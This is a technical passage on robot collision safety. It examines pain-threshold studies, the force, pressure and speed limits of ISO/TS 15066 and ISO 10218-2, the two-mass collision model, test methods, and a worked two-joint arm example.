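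The threshold in the model can also vary with the proportion of men in the group, since men's and women's thresholds differed at some places on the body. The limits proposed in 2022 assume that 70% of the workers are men. *Age and Gender as Factors of Pressure Sensitivity of Pain-Free Persons* (Cámara, Gharbo and Egloff, 2020) notes that earlier studies suggest women are more sensitive to pressure, though by inconsistent amounts. A company that puts robots in a care home with a mostly female staff should probably use lower limits.

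Pain thresholds vary even within small areas of skin, so Behrens and colleagues consider their limits valid only for the points they tested. A standard that applies one limit to the whole forearm goes beyond the data. Results also depend on the method. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes impact tests on 37 people at two places on the body. It found considerable differences from earlier studies and attributes them to the different contact conditions.

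### Doubling the limit for a brief contact

The Mainz study did not include impacts, so ISO/TS 15066 multiplies its clamping limits to obtain limits for transient contact. Zanella and colleagues report that the specification defines transient contact as lasting less than half a second and sets its force and pressure limits at least twice as high as those for clamping.

The pendulum tests provide a check on the multiplier. For blunt contact, the ratio of Fraunhofer's impact limit to its clamping limit ranges from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the dominant index finger, and is below 2 at 17 of the 28 places. Doubling the clamping limit therefore overstates the impact people tolerate on much of the head, trunk and legs, and understates it for most of the hand.

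Behrens and Pliske also fitted a regression model to the force measurements from both probes, separately for each place:

ln(force at which pain begins) = β₀ + β₁ × load + β₂ × shape + personal offset

"Load" is 1 for clamping and 2 for an impact, and "shape" is 1 for the block and 2 for the foam. Going from clamping to an impact thus multiplies the threshold by e^β₁. The effect was statistically significant at all 28 places, so people tolerate more force in a brief contact. However, the multiplier calculated from the published coefficients is only 1.2 at the pelvic bone and exceeds 2 at just four places, all on the hands.

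Doubling a limit that is already too high increases the error. Twice the specification's 140-newton limit for the chest is 280 newtons, whereas the impact tests led to limits of 110 and 120 newtons. A robot could comply with the standard and still hit someone's chest with more than twice the force at which most volunteers reported pain. This would be unpleasant but would not necessarily injure them.

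A bias in the pendulum data makes the impact limits somewhat too low. Some volunteers felt no pain even at the top speed, and the team recorded the highest force reached as their threshold. Since the limit is a third quartile, the bias affects it only where many volunteers reached the top speed without pain. It is unlikely to explain the low ratios on the abdomen and at the temple, where pain usually began at modest forces.

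### Pain, bruises and broken bones

Pain is an unusual basis for a safety limit, because most machines only have to avoid injuring people. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* allows two criteria, the pain threshold and the onset of injury (swelling or a small bruise). The choice between them depends on the collision risk identified in the risk assessment.

The argument for using pain as the limit is that it normally comes before injury. It is the lowest level of stress beyond discomfort that researchers can measure, and they can measure it on volunteers without harming them. The main argument against it is that robots would have to move slowly. Behrens and colleagues expect this and ask whether the loss of productivity is justified. Pain is also subjective, and a person's mood can change the threshold. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, which reports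 tests on 40 people, shows how far above the onset of pain people can tolerate pressure. Pain began at 53 to 148 newtons per square centimetre at joints, muscles and nerves, while people could bear 250 to 410 at some places, including the forehead.

Bruising would be a more objective criterion than pain, but there is little data on it. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruises or swelling begin at about three times the load at which pain begins. Fraunhofer's own injury study was a pilot with groups of 14, 4 and 3 people, and the team waited more than a week between blows to the same person. In their slides about the pilot, Behrens and Elkmann report the opposite, that pain thresholds exceed injury thresholds. They also note that a visual check misses injuries that a magnetic resonance scan reveals. If so, the measured injury threshold depends on how injuries are detected, and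 a designer should not rely on the factor of three.

The pilot study also shows why force alone is a poor guide to harm. In one test, a 16.5-kilogram weight hit a volunteer at 1 metre per second, with a peak force of 928 newtons and a peak pressure of 80 newtons per square centimetre, and the volunteer rated the pain as 3. In another test at nearly the same weight and speed, the force was only 292 newtons, but the pressure was 366 newtons per square centimetre and the rating was 4. Behrens and Elkmann suggest using power density instead, the energy delivered per unit of area and time. In their data, it was the only measure whose thresholds did not depend on the shape of the object.

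A limit based on fractures would allow much more force. The DLR team assumed that the upper jaw breaks at 660 newtons, while Behrens and Pliske's clamping limit for the chewing muscle is 50 newtons. Forces between those two figures can cause bruises, cuts and loosened teeth, which a fracture limit would not prevent. Fracture data are still useful for checking rare worst cases, such as a fault that lets the arm exceed its normal limits.

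Energy to failure is the energy that a body part absorbs before it breaks or tears. It is the area under the curve of force against deformation, so it takes softness into account. The energy at which pain begins can be calculated the same way. If the tissue is treated as a simple spring, the average force and deformation in the impact tests with the block put the onset of pain at about 0.08 joules on the forehead and 1.4 joules on the abdomen. The force was lower on the abdomen, but the flesh gave way by 61 millimetres instead of 2.4. An energy limit would therefore rank these two places in the opposite order to a force limit. DLR's simulated forehead broke at 10 joules, more than a hundred times the energy at which pain began, though the contact conditions were different.

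Engineers like energy limits because they can convert them into speed limits, but the conversion requires knowing how stiff the body is. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, point out that the stiffness values in ISO/TS 15066 came from the same literature survey as its provisional limits and that nobody had verified them on people. Instruments that test robots imitate the body with springs of that stiffness. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that combining the new limits with the old springs would give wrong results, so a standards committee would have to replace both together.

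Pain is a better criterion than bruising for a robot under a learned policy. A bruise limit may be acceptable if contact is very rare, but nobody can predict how often the robot will bump into people, particularly after a policy update. Pain also starts at a lower force than injury, so a pain limit gives some protection against injury even when it is too high for the person the robot touches.

### The people nobody tested

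The volunteers were healthy adults of working age. Fraunhofer rejected applicants past employable age, and doctors excluded anyone with a condition that could cause complications or distort the results. These exclusions were right for the volunteers' safety, and the sample represents factory workers reasonably well. But it leaves out children, most retired people and people who are ill, all of whom would come into contact with home robots.

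More recent work has not filled the gap. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, a study from the same research group, tested 11 men and excluded people with blood-clotting disorders. Many older people take drugs that slow clotting, and they can bruise badly from a knock that would leave no mark on a healthy volunteer.

Lowering the limits by some percentage might not be enough for frail people. A pain limit protects a healthy adult partly because pain begins well before injury. Thin skin and brittle bones reduce that margin, and nerve damage from diabetes can remove it, since the person may feel nothing until after the injury. Someone who is weak or confused may also be unable to pull away, so a contact that would be brief for a factory worker turns into clamping. A designer of home robots should therefore not double the limits on the assumption that contact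 will be brief.

There is hardly any data on children, and no ethics committee is likely to approve a study that hurts them. Children's height also changes which limit applies. A designer might allow a robot working at a table 140 newtons because it is expected to touch people's hands. But the robot could trap a small child's face against the table edge, and 140 newtons is nearly three times the 50 newtons Behrens and Pliske propose for an adult's chewing muscle.

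Until better data exist, the cautious choice for a home is to set the clamping force limit for the most sensitive body part the robot can reach, and to restrict the robot's speed and position to keep it away from heads. Current arms are barely accurate enough for this. Universal Robots states a tolerance of 25 newtons for its force limit, half of that 50-newton figure.

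## ISO 10218-2 and ISO/TS 15066: from a body's limit to a robot's speed and energy

Pain limits are given in newtons, but engineers cannot directly set the force of a blow. They can limit the robot's speed before contact, so ISO's method uses a simple collision model to convert the force limit for a part of the body into the highest speed at which the robot may hit it. The model gives a reasonable first estimate for a blow to the chest or back, but it can be badly wrong for a trapped hand, so installers also need to measure the forces on the finished installation.

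### How the limits entered the standard

ISO published the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 in February 2016 as a supplement to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. It covers power and force limiting, the collaborative method in which the robot may touch people but must stay below set force and pressure limits. ISO warned in the introduction that it expected these limits to change in future editions.

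The limits, which come partly from the Mainz pain study, have not changed yet. ISO confirmed ISO/TS 15066 in 2022 and moved most of its requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2 in February 2025, where Annex M gives the limits with the same values. That month ISO also abandoned an early project to revise the specification. It began another in June 2025, which *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, describes as covering biomechanical thresholds for contact with "robots or moving machine parts". In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), who led the introduction of the 2016 specification and works for Universal Robots, expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard of its own in due course. She also expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 in spring 2027, by which time manufacturers need to comply with the new one.

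### A collaborative application, not a collaborative robot

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the text of ISO 10218-2, calls only applications collaborative and does not use the term "collaborative robot". An application includes the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. This is because the same arm can be fairly harmless with a padded gripper and dangerous with a screwdriver. The workpiece also matters, as in ISO's contrast between a small hot metal bolt and a large box of paper tissues. The Robotic Industries Association's *Technical Report for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2018), an American testing guide, likewise warns that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box".

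This definition is awkward for robots under learned policies. The policy takes the place of a task program, so a company that replaces the policy also changes the validated application. Even if the arm, gripper and table stay the same, the arm may now reach behind a worker, where it never went before.

The standard's requirements are in its numbered clauses and normative annexes. They include clauses on power and force limiting and on validating the biomechanical limits, an annex on the performance of safety functions, and another on the distance to keep between robots and people. Annex M, which contains the force and pressure limits, and Annex N, on how to validate an application, are informative, meaning that they are guidance. An installer therefore has to limit contact force and pressure and check the result, but could in principle justify different limits, such as the lower ones from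 Fraunhofer's tests. Most installers will probably use Annex M, because then they do not have to defend their own numbers.

The standard applies to workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, healthcare, and lifting or transporting people. It also excludes the hazards created by the movement of a mobile platform carrying a robot, and inherently dangerous loads such as acids. It therefore covers a robot arm in a warehouse or laboratory but not the same arm in a kitchen, shop or hospital ward. A maker of home robots can use the method but cannot claim that the standard covers the product.

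### Two masses and a spring

The model treats contact as a collision between two masses with a spring between them, as in the DLR team's model of head impacts. The robot has effective mass m_R and moves at speed v, the body part has mass m_H and is at rest, and a spring of stiffness k represents the soft tissue.

When they collide, the spring compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up. The spring is at its shortest, and the force at its highest, at the moment when both are moving at the same speed, v_c. Momentum does not change during the collision, so

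m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × v_c

The kinetic energy was ½ m_R v² before contact and is ½ (m_R + m_H) v_c² at this moment. Substituting for v_c and subtracting gives the energy that has gone into the spring:

energy in the tissue = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R × m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. It is smaller than either mass, and if one is much lighter than the other, μ is close to the lighter one.

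A spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with a force F = kx and stores ½kx² of energy. In terms of the force, that energy is

U = F² ÷ (2k)

If F is the force limit for the body part, U is the most energy that its tissue may take up. Setting ½ μ v² equal to U gives the permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(kμ) = √(2U ÷ μ)

Zanella and colleagues give the same derivation, but in the last form of their speed formula, U is a misprint for the square root of 2U.

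### A blow to the chest, and to other places

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits someone's chest. The force limit for a brief contact is 280 newtons, twice the clamping limit of 140. In the model, the chest has a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre.

- The tissue may take up 280² ÷ (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules.
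- The reduced mass is 10 × 40 ÷ 50, or 8 kilograms.
- The permitted speed is 280 ÷ √(25,000 × 8), or about 0.63 metres per second.

At that speed the robot carries about 2 joules of kinetic energy. Four fifths of it compresses the chest by 11 millimetres, and the rest keeps the robot and the person moving together. The force peaks after about 28 milliseconds.

The stiffness is the least certain of these inputs. Engineers commonly quote 25 newtons per millimetre for the chest, and Inmotion's *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits*, a vendor's reference page, gives a range from 10 for the abdomen to 150 for the skull. The chest speeds that Zanella and colleagues calculated for a Franka arm are about 10% higher than these inputs would give, although their speeds for the back agree with the formula to within about 1%. The discrepancy matters little for a first estimate. The formula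 contains the square root of the stiffness, so reducing the chest's stiffness from 25 to 20 would raise the permitted speed by only 12%.

The model leaves out any reaction by the robot, so it overestimates the contact force for an arm that detects contact quickly and backs away. For DLR's chest test at 0.7 metres per second, it predicts about 210 newtons, but the reacting arm produced 75 newtons or less.

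The permitted speed varies greatly with the body part. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, list a mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 35 newtons per millimetre and a brief-contact limit of 420 newtons for the back. For the hand, they list 0.6 kilograms, 75 newtons per millimetre and 280 newtons. The table shows the speeds calculated from these inputs for the 10-kilogram robot. The last two columns use half the force limit, as the specification requires for clamping.

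| Body part | Brief contact, free to recoil (m/s) | Clamping limit, body part modelled as free (m/s) | Clamping limit, body part modelled as fixed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Back | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Hand | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

A robot may hit a free hand at more than twice the speed allowed for the chest, because the hand is light enough for the robot to push away easily. The higher speed is useful only if any contact is sure to be with a hand, since at 1.36 metres per second the same robot would hit a chest with about 610 newtons.

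### How heavy is the robot?

The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, M, plus the mass of the load, m_L:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

This is easy to calculate but takes no account of the arm's pose or the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues prefer a formula that does:

m_u(q) = 1 ÷ (uᵀ J(q) M(q)⁻¹ J(q)ᵀ u)

In this formula, q is the set of joint angles and u is the direction of impact. The matrix J(q) converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, and the matrix M(q) describes how the arm's mass resists acceleration of the joints. The result equals the force of a push on the arm in the direction u divided by the acceleration it produces.

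The simple rule is usually too cautious. It gives a mass of 5.5 kilograms for an unloaded Franka arm, while Kirschner and colleagues calculated 2.9 kilograms with the second formula for the pose they tested. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit "severely conservative", and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) states that the rule overstates the mass.

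Zanella and colleagues calculated how much the simple rule lowers the permitted speed. They placed the hand of a simulated Franka arm, pointing downwards, at points 5 centimetres apart throughout its workspace and considered impacts in 20 directions at each point. For the trunk and legs, the average speed permitted by the simple rule was 56% to 58% of what the second formula allowed. For the hands it was 90%, because the reduced mass depends almost entirely on the light human hand.

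In some poses, though, the rule underestimates the danger. If the arm is almost straight and hits someone along its length, the joints can hardly give way in that direction, and the effective mass becomes very large. If the true effective mass in the chest example were 20 kilograms instead of 10, the force at 0.63 metres per second would be about 360 newtons, not 280. ISO/TS 15066 partly deals with this by requiring people to avoid contact in such poses. An engineer can check that a fixed program never uses them near a person, but a learned policy may straighten the arm whenever it reaches for something far away.

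The second formula also requires the correct load, so a policy that picks up unweighed objects introduces the same error here as in the estimate of external torque.

### When the body part cannot move away

The specification lowers the force limit for clamping, but it keeps the model in which the body part can recoil. Zanella and colleagues point out that a trapped body part behaves as if it had infinite mass. The reduced mass then equals the robot's effective mass, and the permitted speed is

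v = F ÷ √(k × m_R)

The difference is small for the chest, which at 40 kilograms hardly moves anyway. For the hand, the specification's version allows a dangerous 0.68 metres per second, where the fixed-hand formula allows 0.16. At the higher speed, the model predicts about 590 newtons on a trapped hand, over four times the limit of 140. The problem is smaller for the arms and neck. It does not arise for the legs, because the specification already sets the mass of the thigh, knee and lower leg to the whole body's 75 kilograms, on the grounds that someone standing cannot pull a leg away.

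Neither version of the model includes the motors, which can push a trapped hand past the limit even if the arm arrived slowly. A speed calculated from the model therefore needs a torque or force limit as well.

Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula on four commercial arms, made by KUKA, Techman, Universal Robots and Franka Emika. They drove each arm into a fixed measuring device that imitated a trapped hand, aiming for a force of 280 newtons. They did not run the arms at the speeds for a free hand, about 1.25 metres per second, because they expected the force to exceed the device's maximum of 500 newtons. At the lower speeds for an immovable hand, between 0.28 and 0.40 metres per second, the forces ranged from 228 to 427 newtons. At the same speed, an arm pushed harder near the centre of its workspace than further out.

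The Franka arm's results show the risk of improving only the estimate of mass. The simple rule permitted a speed of 0.40 metres per second, and the highest force was 289 newtons. The pose-dependent formula gave a lower mass and so permitted 0.55 metres per second, at which the force reached 413 newtons. The simple rule's overestimate of mass had probably compensated for factors the model omits, such as the arm's braking distance and how quickly it detects contact. Correcting only the mass removes that accidental safety margin. For the back, the same model overestimated the force, by more than 100 newtons in every test that treated the back as immovable. Kirschner and colleagues recommend measuring the force in such contacts instead of calculating it.

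They also found that the specification defines its two kinds of contact inconsistently. In one place, a contact is transient if the body part can recoil, but in another it must also be short. Suppose an arm strikes a hand lying on a table, detects the contact and retreats within a fifth of a second. The hand could not recoil, which suggests the clamping limit of 140 newtons, but the contact was brief, which suggests the transient limit of 280 newtons. A white paper from TÜV Austria, a testing company, classifies a contact as transient if it lasts no more than half a second and the person can withdraw afterwards, which favours the higher limit. The lower limit is safer, though Kirschner and colleagues think it slows the robot unnecessarily.

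Some researchers go further and require the robot's whole kinetic energy to stay below U for every contact. Zanella and colleagues criticise this rule as too cautious when the person can recoil. For the free hand, the rule would allow the 10-kilogram robot 0.5 joules instead of 9.2. However, a robot that cannot detect whether there is a wall or table behind the person has to move as if there is one. If it also cannot detect which body part it might hit, it has to use the limit for the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that these two constraints together limit the Franka arm to 0.10 metres per second, a speed at which carrying a cup 80 centimetres would take eight seconds.

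They estimate that a robot able to recognise body parts and open space could often move more than ten times as fast. But the speed limit would then depend on the cameras and the software that interprets their images. If a neural network misclassifies a face as a forearm, the drive will enforce the forearm's limit.

### Lost energy and contact area

ISO/TS 15066 derives its speed limit by assuming that the collision is fully inelastic and that the person's tissue absorbs all the lost kinetic energy. Real collisions are usually more elastic. Zanella and colleagues show that assuming an inelastic collision is unnecessary, because the force peaks when the spring representing the tissue is most compressed, before the two masses bounce apart or stay together. Assuming inelasticity therefore makes the standard neither more cautious nor more dangerous. Assuming that the tissue absorbs all the energy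 is cautious, because the robot's padding and flexible joints absorb some of it.

Contact area is harder to deal with, because it depends on which part of the robot touches the person and at what angle. Zanella and colleagues write that the permitted speed is proportional to the area, so increasing the contact from 1 to 2 square centimetres doubles the permitted speed. This is true only until the separate force limit becomes the stricter one.

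For the breastbone, the clamping pressure limit of 120 newtons per square centimetre doubles to 240 for a brief contact. If the pressure were even, a contact of 1 square centimetre could reach 240 newtons, and one of 1.17 square centimetres would reach the force limit of 280 newtons. Above that area the force limit applies, so going from 1 to 2 square centimetres would raise the permitted speed by only 17%.

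Zanella and colleagues also write that the specification's force limits generally assume a contact area of 1 square centimetre or less, and that engineers can adjust them when they know the real area. The Robotic Industries Association instead traces the force limits to studies of minor injury. An engineer who multiplied 280 newtons by the area of a large pad would therefore set the limit dangerously high. The opposite mistake is to design only for contact with the robot's smooth shell and overlook an object in its gripper, such as a fork.

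### Measuring a finished installation

*Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* (Vincent and Dossogne, 2021) explains that the 2016 specification contained limits and formulas but no guidance on testing. The Robotic Industries Association's 2018 report provided this guidance in the United States and became the basis of Annex N. ISO/PAS 5672, *Robotics* (ISO, 2023), describes the methods in more detail. A specification of this type can last at most six years, so ISO will have to turn it into a standard or withdraw it by late 2029.

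A pressure-force measurement device stands in for the body part. It has a spring and a damping element chosen for the body region, and its sensors measure the force and how the pressure varies across the surface. To test clamping, the tester fixes the device to a rigid support where the robot could trap somebody and lets the robot run into it. To test a free impact, the tester can use a device whose measuring unit moves away when struck, or use a fixed device and convert its readings.

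In the two-mass model, a fixed device struck by the 10-kilogram robot measures 12% more force than a free chest would experience, and over four times as much as a free hand would. The reading also depends on the stiffness of the device's spring. IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, publishes a conversion table because the springs in real devices do not always match the stiffness of the body. If a tester used a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre to represent a chest with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the same impact energy would produce 1.7 times the force.

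COVR, a European research project, has published test protocols that anyone can follow. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021) covers clamping, and *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* covers free impacts. In both, the tester compares the measured force and pressure with the limits in ISO/TS 15066.

Kirschner and colleagues needed about six attempts and nearly an hour, including set-up, to find the highest acceptable speed at one position for one body part. They estimate that three positions and two body parts would take more than five hours, not counting pressure measurements or changes to the robot's path. The Robotic Industries Association lists modifications and repairs among the occasions to consider a new test. To save time, Kirschner and colleagues propose maps of the forces that a given robot model produces at different speeds and positions. An installer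 could look up a speed likely to be acceptable and then confirm it with a few measurements.

ISO does not specify how to find the contacts worth measuring and leaves this to the risk assessment. With a fixed program, an engineer can watch the arm repeat its movements and note each place where it could catch a hand. A learned policy may take a different path each time, so the engineer has to consider every place the arm can reach within its certified position limits. If the policy can also rearrange objects on the table, it can create new pinch points after the test.

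ISO/PAS 5672 applies to professional use in industry and services, a wider scope than that of ISO 10218-2. It excludes consumer and medical robots, although ISO notes that the measurement methods may suit them, and it does not cover friction on the skin or falls. The American report also leaves out forces due to the person's own movement. If someone walks at 1.4 metres per second into the stationary arm of the chest example, the model predicts about 630 newtons, more than twice the limit, and limiting the robot's speed cannot prevent that.

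### A proposal for machines in general

Sliding doors, lifting tables and many other machines also touch people, and a separate ISO committee has been trying since at least 2018 to agree on limits for them. Its document, ISO/TR 21260, began as a draft International Standard, but the committee restarted it in 2020 as a technical report, which gives information and sets no requirements.

The final draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) covers contact with adults up to and including the shoulders, and tells designers to prevent contact any higher. Its limits depend on the type of contact and how often it happens. The strictest limits, which are below the pain threshold, apply to contacts of any frequency. Higher limits, which carry a greater risk of slight injuries such as small bruises, apply if the same person will experience the contact no more than once a day. Sliding contact has a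 separate group of limits. The draft does not cover sharp edges or falls after the contact.

The draft's force limits are much lower than the robot standard's. The table compares them for the chest, and its last column applies the two-mass model to the same 10-kilogram robot.

| Source of the limit | Clamping force (N) | Impact force (N) | Permitted impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066 and Annex M | 140 | 280 | 0.63 |
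| Draft ISO/TR 21260, at most once a day | 43 | 120 | 0.27 |
| Draft ISO/TR 21260, any frequency | 22 | 44 | 0.10 |

The values are low partly because the draft applies the same limits to the whole body below the neck, so they have to suit its more sensitive parts. The force limits also match what the draft's pressure limits would permit on its minimum contact area of 0.8 square centimetres. The draft therefore allows no more force from a broad padded surface, although people tolerate much more total force when it is spread out. It also limits energy to 0.18 joules per square centimetre for frequent impacts and 1 joule for rare ones.

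Grouping contacts by frequency makes sense for a machine that repeats one movement. For a robot under a learned policy, nobody can promise that a given person will be hit no more than once a day, so a designer who used the draft would have to choose the limits that apply however often contact occurs. An arm allowed to press with only 22 newtons can still pass someone a cup, but it cannot do much heavy work near people.

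In September 2025, Certifico's *ISO/TR 21260* (2025), a notice from an Italian safety publisher, listed the draft as being prepared for publication. ISO referred it back to the committee on 6 October 2025, so its limits are still proposals. The new project to revise ISO/TS 15066 also covers moving machine parts, and the two committees could set different limits for the same contact.

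## A two-joint arm worked through: from pinch points and impact energy to joint limits

This example uses an invented two-joint arm that is simple enough to analyse by hand but has most of the problems of a real one. The upper arm and forearm are each 0.4 metres long. The forearm weighs 2 kilograms, evenly distributed along its length, and the arm carries a 2-kilogram payload at its tip. The elbow drive can produce 30 newton metres of torque. At first, the shoulder stays still and only a person's hand is at risk.

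### From a contact force to joint torques

A contact force loads every joint between the base and the point of contact, each according to its own lever arm. Engineers write this for all joints at once as

τ = JᵀF

F is the contact force and τ is the list of corresponding joint torques. J is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. J can be used for both speeds and torques because the power has to match, so torque times joint speed, added up over the joints, equals force times the speed of the contact point.

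For an arm that moves in a flat plane, the equation comes down to two lines:

shoulder torque = x × F_y − y × F_x

elbow torque = (x − x_e) × F_y − (y − y_e) × F_x

Here (x, y) is the contact point and (x_e, y_e) is the elbow, both measured from the shoulder. Suppose the upper arm is level and the forearm points straight up. A horizontal force of 50 newtons at the tip corresponds to a torque of 20 newton metres at the shoulder and 20 at the elbow. A vertical force of 50 newtons also corresponds to 20 at the shoulder, but it produces no torque at the elbow because it passes through the elbow's axis. In that pose, even a very low elbow torque limit does not restrict vertical force at the tip.

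A hand can also be squeezed between the two links. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) treats such a clamp as two forces, one on each link, and maps both through the matrix. (A parallel robot moves one platform with several jointed legs.) In the two-joint arm, the two forces are equal and opposite, so their effects at the shoulder cancel. Only the elbow carries the load, so a torque limit at the shoulder can't reduce the squeeze and a torque sensor there can't detect it.

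### A hand in the crook of the elbow

If the hand is 5 centimetres from the elbow's axis, an elbow torque of 30 newton metres presses on it with 30 ÷ 0.05, or 600 newtons. The clamping limit for a hand is 140 newtons, which limits the torque to 7 newton metres at that distance.

The obvious fix is to clamp the drive's total torque at 7. But the drive also has to hold the arm up. The forearm's weight acts halfway along it and the payload's weight acts at the tip, so with the forearm level the elbow needs

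2 × 9.81 × 0.2 + 2 × 9.81 × 0.4 ≈ 11.8 newton metres

With a clamp at 7, the forearm would fall.

The 600-newton figure also assumes that the forearm swings horizontally. If a level forearm closes upwards on the hand, gravity takes up part of the drive's torque and the squeeze falls to about 360 newtons. If it closes downwards, gravity adds to the drive and the squeeze rises to about 840. Even with the motor switched off and the brake released, the weight of the forearm and payload would press on the hand with 235 newtons. A total-torque clamp can therefore fail to protect a hand under the forearm even when it is set too low to hold the arm up.

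### Limiting the external torque

The drive can instead keep its torque within 7 newton metres of the torque needed to hold the arm up. When the forearm is level, the drive may produce between 4.8 and 18.8 newton metres upwards. When the forearm hangs straight down, no torque is needed to hold it, so the drive may produce up to 7 newton metres in either direction. In the level pose, the drive still pushes slightly upwards even when the robot presses down, so the downward force comes from the arm's weight.

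This limit barely slows the arm. The forearm and payload together have a moment of inertia (the rotational counterpart of mass) of 0.43 kilogram metres squared about the elbow. A torque of 7 newton metres accelerates them at about 16 radians per second squared, so the elbow reaches one radian per second in 0.06 seconds. The arm does lose strength at the tip, where 7 newton metres produces a force of 17.5 newtons. It can still lift its payload, because the torque that counters gravity doesn't count against the limit, but it may be unable to open a sticking drawer.

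The payload setting is the weak point. If the arm picks up its 2-kilogram payload while the controller is still set for an empty gripper, the permitted torque range is too low by 7.8 newton metres. The arm can no longer hold its load level, and a downward squeeze in the crook can reach about 300 newtons instead of 140.

### Stops, gaps and covers

If the elbow can't close far enough to reach the hand, its torque matters much less. ISO 13854 gives minimum gaps for this purpose. It covers any place where two moving parts approach each other or one approaches a fixed part. The table in the first edition, from 1996, includes these values:

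| Body part | Minimum gap (mm) |
|---|---|
| Finger | 25 |
| Hand, wrist or fist | 100 |
| Arm | 120 |
| Head, in the least favourable position | 300 |
| Whole body | 500 |

ISO describes the current edition, from 2017, as a minor revision. Under this edition, designers should use the gap for the largest body part foreseeably at risk and consider children and bulky clothing. The gaps address only crushing, so they do not protect anyone from a blow.

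The standard suits two parallel plates better than an elbow. If φ is the angle between two thin links, the gap between them at a distance r from the elbow's axis is

gap = 2 × r × sin(φ/2)

At 5 centimetres from the axis, the gap is 100 millimetres only when the arm is completely straight, so no useful joint stop can protect a hand there, and something has to fill the crook. If a cover fills the first 10 centimetres, a stop at 60 degrees between the links is enough. Real links are thicker than this assumes. If each is 8 centimetres thick, the stop has to be at about 99 degrees, which keeps the tip at least 61 centimetres from the shoulder. The arm then loses the inner 58% of the area it could otherwise reach.

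ISO also describes an arrangement that loses less area, a guard whose opening is too small for larger body parts. A guard that admits only fingers would allow the thick-linked arm to close to about 57 degrees, which reduces the area by 23%. A head would still need a gap of 300 millimetres, but it would be far enough from the elbow that an external torque of 7 newton metres would press on it with less force, 23 newtons at 30 centimetres from the axis.

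Designers can also account for clamping before they build a robot. *Towards Optimized Parallel Robots for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) scores candidate designs partly on the smallest angle between links during a movement. It also calculates the torque that a critical contact with a hand would produce at the actuators, and treats the lowest value as the worst case, because a contact that produces little torque is hard to detect. The two-joint arm has this problem in its crook, where 140 newtons at right angles to the forearm produces only 7 newton metres of torque at the elbow, compared with 56 when the same force acts at the tip.

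Soft padding helps more with blows than with clamping. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, made 2,250 collision measurements on three robots, with and without a commercial air-filled cover. When the struck device could move away, the padding alone reduced the peak force by about 40%. When the device was fixed, padding on a UR10e reduced it by only 6% on average. The cover also absorbs the start of the collision, so the robot's own sensors detect it later.

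The cover they tested also has pressure sensors that can stop the robot. With the strictest stop, the peak on the fixed device was 56% lower than with no cover, but the arm then stayed in place and kept applying some clamping force. The controller in the 2023 work on parallel robots instead classifies the contact as clamping and then opens the closing leg to release the person.

### Limits that change with posture

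A constant limit of 7 newton metres is stricter than necessary in some poses. If a hand is between the arm's tip and a table, with the elbow well bent, the full 30 newton metres produces a force of 75 newtons. Adding the arm's weight keeps the total under 140 newtons. The crook of the elbow becomes dangerous only as the links fold together.

An almost straight arm is dangerous for another reason, the knee-joint effect. By the formula given earlier for two equal links, a torque of 30 newton metres keeps the force along the arm below 140 newtons only if the elbow is bent by at least 65 degrees from straight. With 7 newton metres, a bend of 15 degrees is enough. Stopping the elbow 15 degrees short of straight shortens the arm's reach by only 7 millimetres.

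So a designer could allow 30 newton metres in the middle of the elbow's range and less towards both ends. For the thick-linked arm, that middle runs only from 65 to 81 degrees of bend. Below 65 degrees the knee-joint effect is too strong, and above 81 degrees, where the links are 99 degrees apart, the gap is too narrow for a hand. A shelf edge beside the elbow would also bring back the 5-centimetre lever arm in any posture. An arm under a learned policy may reach past shelves that nobody considered, so the constant limit seems the better choice for it.

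### How fast a limited torque can swing the forearm

In a horizontal swing, gravity plays no part, and the work done by the drive is torque times angle. Over one radian, 30 newton metres does 30 joules of work. All of it goes into movement:

½ × 0.43 × (elbow speed)² = 30

In 0.17 seconds, the elbow reaches about 11.9 radians per second and the tip 4.7 metres per second, without the torque exceeding its limit. A policy that replans every 0.4 seconds, like the humanoid policy described at the start, could begin and finish the swing before it uses a new image.

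The two-mass model gives the speeds at which the tip may hit a hand. The effective mass at the tip is the moment of inertia divided by the square of the forearm's length, which gives 2.7 kilograms. The hand has a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre.

| | Free hand | Trapped hand |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit | 280 N | 140 N |
| Permitted tip speed | 1.5 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
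| Permitted elbow speed | 3.7 rad/s | 0.78 rad/s |
| Angle in which 30 N m reaches that speed | 5.4° | 0.25° |
| Angle in which 7 N m reaches that speed | 23° | 1.1° |

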